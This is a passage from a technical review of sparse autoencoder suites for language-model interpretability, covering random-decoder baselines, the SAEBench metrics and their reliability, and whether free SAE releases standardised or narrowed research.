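left for something it has learned. It can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves 0.31, editing fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. This suggests that the score does not need much learning in the decoder, but even then the directions were far from random.

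Both decoder baselines still trained the encoder, which determines which texts activate a latent. That makes it less surprising that latents in the second row scored 0.88 for interpretability, close to the trained SAE's 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The same study also tested SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs, given the correct width and L0, each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

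The two figures are compatible because common features account for most of the variance. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing nearly every rare feature. The numbers may not carry over to language models, because the artificial activations had an unusually high density of active features. They had one for every five dimensions, compared with one active latent for every 32 dimensions in the Gemma Scope demo SAE.

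Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current metrics, not a verdict against SAEs. Their results may also help explain why the seed matters. In one JumpReLU SAE, most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points after 5% of training, although explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. If directions stay near where they began, runs with different seeds will end up with different latents. Longer training should weaken this effect, and Paulo and Belrose found that it increased agreement between seeds. Most Gemma Scope SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as the SAEs in the Korznikov study, so they may have moved further from their random start and may beat frozen baselines by more.

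Random baselines would be especially informative for studies that search a whole suite for the best latent, because among tens of thousands of latents, a few will track almost any concept by chance. Ferrando and colleagues guarded against this with separate test data and random latents. A stricter check of their "unknown" latent would be to repeat the entire search in a frozen-decoder dictionary of the same width and measure how strongly the best latent found there changes the model's refusals.

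## Did the suites standardise research or narrow it?

Free SAE suites may have standardised research by giving separate groups the same SAEs to test. If so, groups should be reusing those SAEs and settling disagreements with them. The suites may also have narrowed research by drawing it towards the few models and layers they cover. Comparing the models and SAEs that papers used before and after the releases would test this. Free SAEs may also have kept researchers working on SAEs when other methods deserved the effort. Showing that would require figures on how researchers divide their work among methods, and some reason to think the releases changed that division.

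### A common language

Zhengfu He and colleagues hoped that Llama Scope would become a "common language" for researchers. The debate over steering shows how a shared suite can do this, in this case Gemma Scope. Wu and colleagues found in AxBench that SAE latents steered poorly. Arad and colleagues replied that better-chosen latents did well, and Jørgensen and Hansen traced much of the problem to the labels. All of them used released SAEs for Gemma 2, so the later groups could change the choice of latents or the labels while keeping the same SAEs. If each group had trained its own, it would have been much harder to tell whether poor results came from the labels or the SAEs.

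Shared software and teaching material also help standardise research. Decode Research's SAELens page for Qwen3.5-27B lists each of Qwen's SAEs by name, position in the model and width, so researchers can load them much as they load Google's. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, ARENA, a training course in AI safety, will switch its exercises from the 2024 suite to the new one. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* uses public models, SAEs and labels in order to audit the tools that practitioners use. Such an audit is worthwhile only if many people use the same tools.

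However, using a shared dictionary does not ensure that an experiment is controlled. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B alongside BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that the researchers trained themselves on about 50 million tokens. Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on different text, using at least 4 billion tokens. If the Gemma Scope SAEs score higher, the reason could be their design, the text they were trained on or the use of at least 80 times as many training tokens.

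### SAEBench's eight measures

To compare designs fairly, researchers need SAEs that differ only in design. The suites don't provide these, because each one uses essentially the same design for all its SAEs. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their own. They covered seven designs, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values from 20 to 640, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. A full grid would have

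7 designs × 3 widths × 6 sparsity levels × 2 models = 252 SAEs

which fits their total of "over 200". Each SAE trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The team scored these SAEs, along with a selection from Gemma Scope, on eight measures.

| Measure | Procedure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with their reconstructions and measure the model's next-token loss | Check that the SAE preserves what the model needs |
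| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then predict which of 14 texts activate it | Check that people could understand the latent |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier on the one, two or five latents most related to a concept | Check that a few latents match a known concept |
| RAVEL | Copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model puts Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French | Check that separate latents hold separate facts |
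| Absorption | Measure how much of the first-letter signal comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter | Find gaps in general latents |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents that fire on texts about dangerous biology, then test the model on biology and other subjects | Check that an edit removes only one subject |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Zero the latents for gender to correct a classifier that confuses gender with profession | Check that a few latents contain a whole concept |
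| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zero the latents for one profession and compare the damage to the classifiers for all professions | Check that different concepts use different latents |

Loss recovered is the traditional measure of fidelity:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. For the layer 12 Gemma Scope SAE on Neuronpedia, with losses of 2.94, 3.05 and 12.44, the score is 0.988. An SAE that raised the loss twice as much would still score 0.977, because zeroing the activation raises it far more.

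The absorption score is the fraction of the main and absorbing latents' combined contribution along a letter's probe direction that comes from the absorbing latents. If the main latent for S contributes 3 units on some word and an absorbing latent contributes 1, the word scores 0.25. Chanin and colleagues' original test would have missed this case because the main latent still fires.

Karvonen and colleagues developed SCR and TPP from earlier work by Marks and colleagues. If every doctor in a classifier's training texts is a man and every nurse is a woman, the classifier will partly learn to detect gender. If zeroing 20 gender latents makes it much better at recognising professions in balanced texts, those latents contained most of what the SAE represents about gender. If it improves only slightly, the remaining gender information must be spread over other latents or left in the reconstruction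 error.

### Better reconstruction did not mean better SAEs

At an L0 below 100, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs in the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. But at an L0 between 40 and 200, the range in which most researchers work, they did best on five of the eight measures (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP). The other designs' rankings also varied by measure. SAEs trained with P-annealing, which gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty, had less absorption than Gated SAEs but reconstructed activations less well. The old ReLU design was the worst at preserving the model's loss, but it produced the best single-latent classifiers once its L0 exceeded 200.

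Making a dictionary wider usually improved loss recovered and automated interpretability. But absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR scores fell in most. The 2024 suites' builders mostly judged their SAEs by reconstruction and automatic labels alone, which would have shown only the benefits of width.

No single L0 was best for everything, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. Gemma Scope's canonical SAEs, with L0 values near 100, are well inside this range. Llama Scope's SAEs are at the lower edge of the range, and some of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs that Google recommends are below it.

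These results probably influenced later releases. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, who co-wrote SAEBench, later worked on Gemma Scope 2, which uses Matryoshka training. A shared benchmark can spread a good design faster than each group's private tests, but any errors in the benchmark can spread too.

### Can researchers rely on the benchmark?

David Chanin, another of SAEBench's authors, later tested whether its measures deserve their influence. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls it "the de-facto standard" and examines six of its scores, including a newer version of sparse probing. He ran each one five times on the same canonical Gemma Scope SAE, with 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed of the test. Since the SAE stayed the same, any variation in its scores had to be noise. If s is the standard deviation over the five runs,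 two SAEs tested once each have to differ by about

2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is statistically reliable.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 tasks, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

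For TPP with 50 latents, two SAEs must differ by nearly as much as the whole score to be told apart. The automated interpretability score is consistent, but high scores are easy to get. Ten of the 14 texts in each test are random, and most latents rarely activate on random text. If the score is plain accuracy, a judge that always answered "no" would get about 0.71 (10/14).

SCR and TPP also had problems that more runs would not solve. When Chanin zeroed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. He then trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations whose true features he knew. At SCR's standard setting of ten latents, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 SAEs. He recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

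This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since two of their five wins were on SCR and TPP. Sparse probing and RAVEL's overall score did better in the audit, which did not cover absorption. Chanin also compared four Matryoshka variants, each trained from three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores could reliably separate the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, the kind of evidence that SAEBench was supposed to supplement. A small gain on the standard benchmark from one training run may therefore be luck, and other groups may build on it because they trust the benchmark.

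### Which models and SAEs do researchers use?

There seems to be no systematic count of the models and dictionaries that SAE papers use, and download figures can't replace one. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of the Gemma Scope collection for the 2B model's residual stream, according to Google's model card. In May 2026, one set of *Qwen-Scope* SAEs for Qwen3.5-2B had 168 downloads in the previous month. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026), a single SAE, had nine in July. The Llama Scope page had 26 likes in June, but likes aren't comparable with downloads. Even comparable figures would be a poor measure of research use, because a whole laboratory can share one download and many downloads may lead to no experiment.

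The best available count comes from a neighbouring subject, research on what language models know about syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on it, collected up to the end of July 2025. BERT, a Google model from 2018, accounted for 30% of the results, and four models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT) accounted for 62%. The review attributes BERT's lead to its early availability, strong performance and suitability for many questions. BERT reached that position without needing a suite of SAEs, so researchers evidently tend to gather around a convenient model anyway. Heavy use of Gemma 2 would therefore not by itself prove that Gemma Scope narrowed the field.

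Before Gemma Scope, GPT-2 Small and the Pythia family were the convenient models for SAE research, and other interpretability researchers used them too. For example, a 2024 study of how models handle statements that contradict known facts used GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats that study and adds Llama-3.1-8B to see whether the results carry over.

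Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B appears often in recent SAE studies. Li and colleagues examined the geometry of a dictionary at that layer. The layer also appears in SAEBench, Chanin's audit, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work on L0, and Korznikov and colleagues' work on random baselines. These six papers are examples rather than a representative sample, but one dates from October 2026, more than two years after Gemma Scope's release.

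The suite's coverage may be part of the reason. Lieberum and colleagues' download page lists SAEs of seven widths, from 16,384 to about a million, for layer 12 of the 2B model, but only two widths for most other layers. Anyone who wants to compare many widths in this model using released SAEs therefore has to use layer 12. For the instruction-tuned 9B model, the page lists SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31, and AxBench tested that model at layers 20 and 31. Cywiński and colleagues had no choice of layer for Llama 3.3 70B, because Goodfire had released only one SAE for it. However, several of the groups that worked at layer 12 trained their own SAEs and could have chosen another layer. They may have wanted results that others could compare, or simply a layer near the middle of the network.

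Research using these suites is hard to call narrower than the earlier work on GPT-2 Small. Gemma 2 2B is about 20 times larger and much more capable, and suites now exist for several model families. But the SAEs that researchers study have become more uniform. At least four groups had published SAEs for GPT-2 Small, while many studies of Gemma 2 rely on SAEs from one team, with one design and one starting seed. Researchers can easily mistake a peculiarity of those training runs for a property of SAEs in general.

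SAEBench gives a reason to worry about relying on one model. Matryoshka SAEs had a clear advantage on SCR in Gemma 2 2B but none in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. They may be right, but a study of either model alone would not have revealed the difference.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because developers build them for particular research or commercial purposes. Most developers also don't release versions trained from different random seeds or checkpoints from earlier in training, though Pythia and OLMo 2 are among the exceptions. The move from Pythia to Gemma therefore gave SAE researchers a better model but made it harder to check whether a result depends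 on a single training run of the language model.

### Why some groups still train their own

Some groups have still trained their own SAEs because the public suites lacked something they needed. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues described the available open SAEs as "limited" and trained their own for Qwen3. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained *REINS-SAE*, a collection for steering Qwen3.5 models towards refusing harmful requests. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* was, according to its model card, the first public TopK SAE for the Qwen3.5 family's residual stream.

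| Self-trained SAEs | Coverage | Tokens per SAE | Missing from the public suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| *REINS-SAE* | Every layer of Qwen3.5-2B and 4B | 350 million | A suite for the 4B model; a mix with extra safety text |
| *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope* | Every layer | 110 million | Any Qwen3.8 model; training on code |
| Kroonen AI's SAE | MLP output of layer 16 in Qwen3.5-9B | 50 million | MLP outputs; a matching SAE for a private fine-tuned model |
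| *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* | One layer | 200 million | Any SAE for the 4B model |

Qwen-Scope covers Qwen3.5-2B, but its SAEs were trained on Qwen's pretraining data with K, the number of active latents, set to 50 or 100. Ding and colleagues set K to 128 and took 50 million of their 350 million training tokens from BeaverTails and PKU SafeRLHF, two safety research datasets of prompts and replies. This gave their SAEs many more examples of harmful requests and refusals to learn from. Timing may also have influenced their decision to train their own, since Qwen-Scope came out only at the end of April 2026 and their paper appears at a conference the same year. Their SAEs left about 10% to 11% of the variance unexplained on average, and under 1% of latents were dead. As the model card notes, these figures don't establish what any latent means.

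*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* shows both a benefit and a drawback of specialised training. Masking the top 1,000 code latents reduced the large model's acceptance of its draft model's predictions by 18.3%, while masking random latents had almost no effect. But the suite also includes earlier checkpoints, from after 50 million tokens, because further training on code made the SAEs worse at handling the model's written reasoning. On the suite's own measure, the penalty for reconstructing that text is 8.5% with the earlier SAEs and 16% with the final ones.

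Other groups train their own SAEs because they need a controlled comparison. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) used 90 SAEs trained for the study, with five designs at six levels of sparsity for each of three models. The public suites combined did not contain such a set.

Training at this scale has also become cheap. Ding and colleagues' 56 SAEs processed

56 × 350,000,000 = 19.6 billion tokens

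in total, about as many as two and a half typical Gemma Scope SAEs. Kroonen AI needed roughly four hours on one consumer graphics card to collect activations and train its SAE. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their measures had nearly reached their final values after 50 million tokens, although they warn that small gains in a score may hide important differences and that wide dictionaries may need more. A ready-made suite therefore saves far more work for someone tracing circuits through every layer than for someone studying one layer.

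The disadvantage is that private SAEs are harder to check. Kroonen AI trained one SAE on a base model and another on a version fine-tuned to have a personality, and reports groups of latents unique to each. It released only the base model's SAE, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. Some of the unique latents may also be unrelated to personality. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for the same model can share as few as 30% of their latents when only the random seed differs. Training a second SAE on the base model with a different seed would show how many "unique" latents to expect by chance.

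### Did free dictionaries crowd out other methods?

No available figures show how much interpretability research went into SAEs before and after the releases, but surveys give a rough idea of the field's variety. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen and colleagues found more than 80 specific methods in 140 mechanistic papers, although many of those papers appeared before Gemma Scope. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) devote about 15 of nearly 130 pages to SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders. They compare them with older ways of extracting features, such as principal component analysis, in only about two pages. Other chapters cover probes, steering, training data and the study of models during training. SAEs seem to dominate the search for features, but not interpretability as a whole.

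Barez and colleagues also list opportunity costs among the risks of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. This concern applies to the whole approach, including methods that compete with SAEs. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a narrower complaint, suggesting that the field had put too much effort into SAEs. Their team had built the most widely tested suite and still moved on to other work, so having good dictionaries doesn't force a group to keep studying them.

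A stronger argument is that free dictionaries make weak studies easy. Anyone can download an SAE with 16,384 latents, run two sets of texts through it and find some latents whose activations differ, with ready-made labels. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* took roughly this approach, although it presented the result as exploratory. If researchers trained the SAE themselves, they would have to look at its reconstruction error and dead latents. A simple probe might answer the same question, but it needs labelled examples, and there is no ready-made label for the direction it finds.

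The same ease of access helped the critics. Engels and colleagues examined the errors of 329 released SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in the early and middle layers of Gemma 2 2B. Kantamneni and colleagues, who produced one of the best-known negative studies, could concentrate on 113 classification tasks and strong baselines because Google and Fudan had already trained the SAEs. Their tasks also gave SAE developers a better test, as they became the basis for the newer version of sparse probing in SAEBench, which Chanin found to be the most reliable measure in his audit.

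However, some of the criticism required newly trained SAEs. Paulo and Belrose had to train their own to change the seed, Korznikov and colleagues to freeze parts of the dictionary, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso to vary L0 under controlled conditions. Released SAEs are enough to show that a method performs badly on some task, but finding out which part of the training caused the problem usually requires new ones.

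Researchers developing alternatives to SAEs use the same models. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies independent component analysis, an older statistical method for separating mixed signals, to Gemma 2 2B. Liu and Han fitted it on one million tokens, while each Gemma Scope SAE was trained on billions. Its scores can be negative, so one component can represent a quantity for which an SAE needs a pair of opposite latents. Because Gemma 2 2B already has SAEs for every layer, anyone can compare the two methods without training an SAE.
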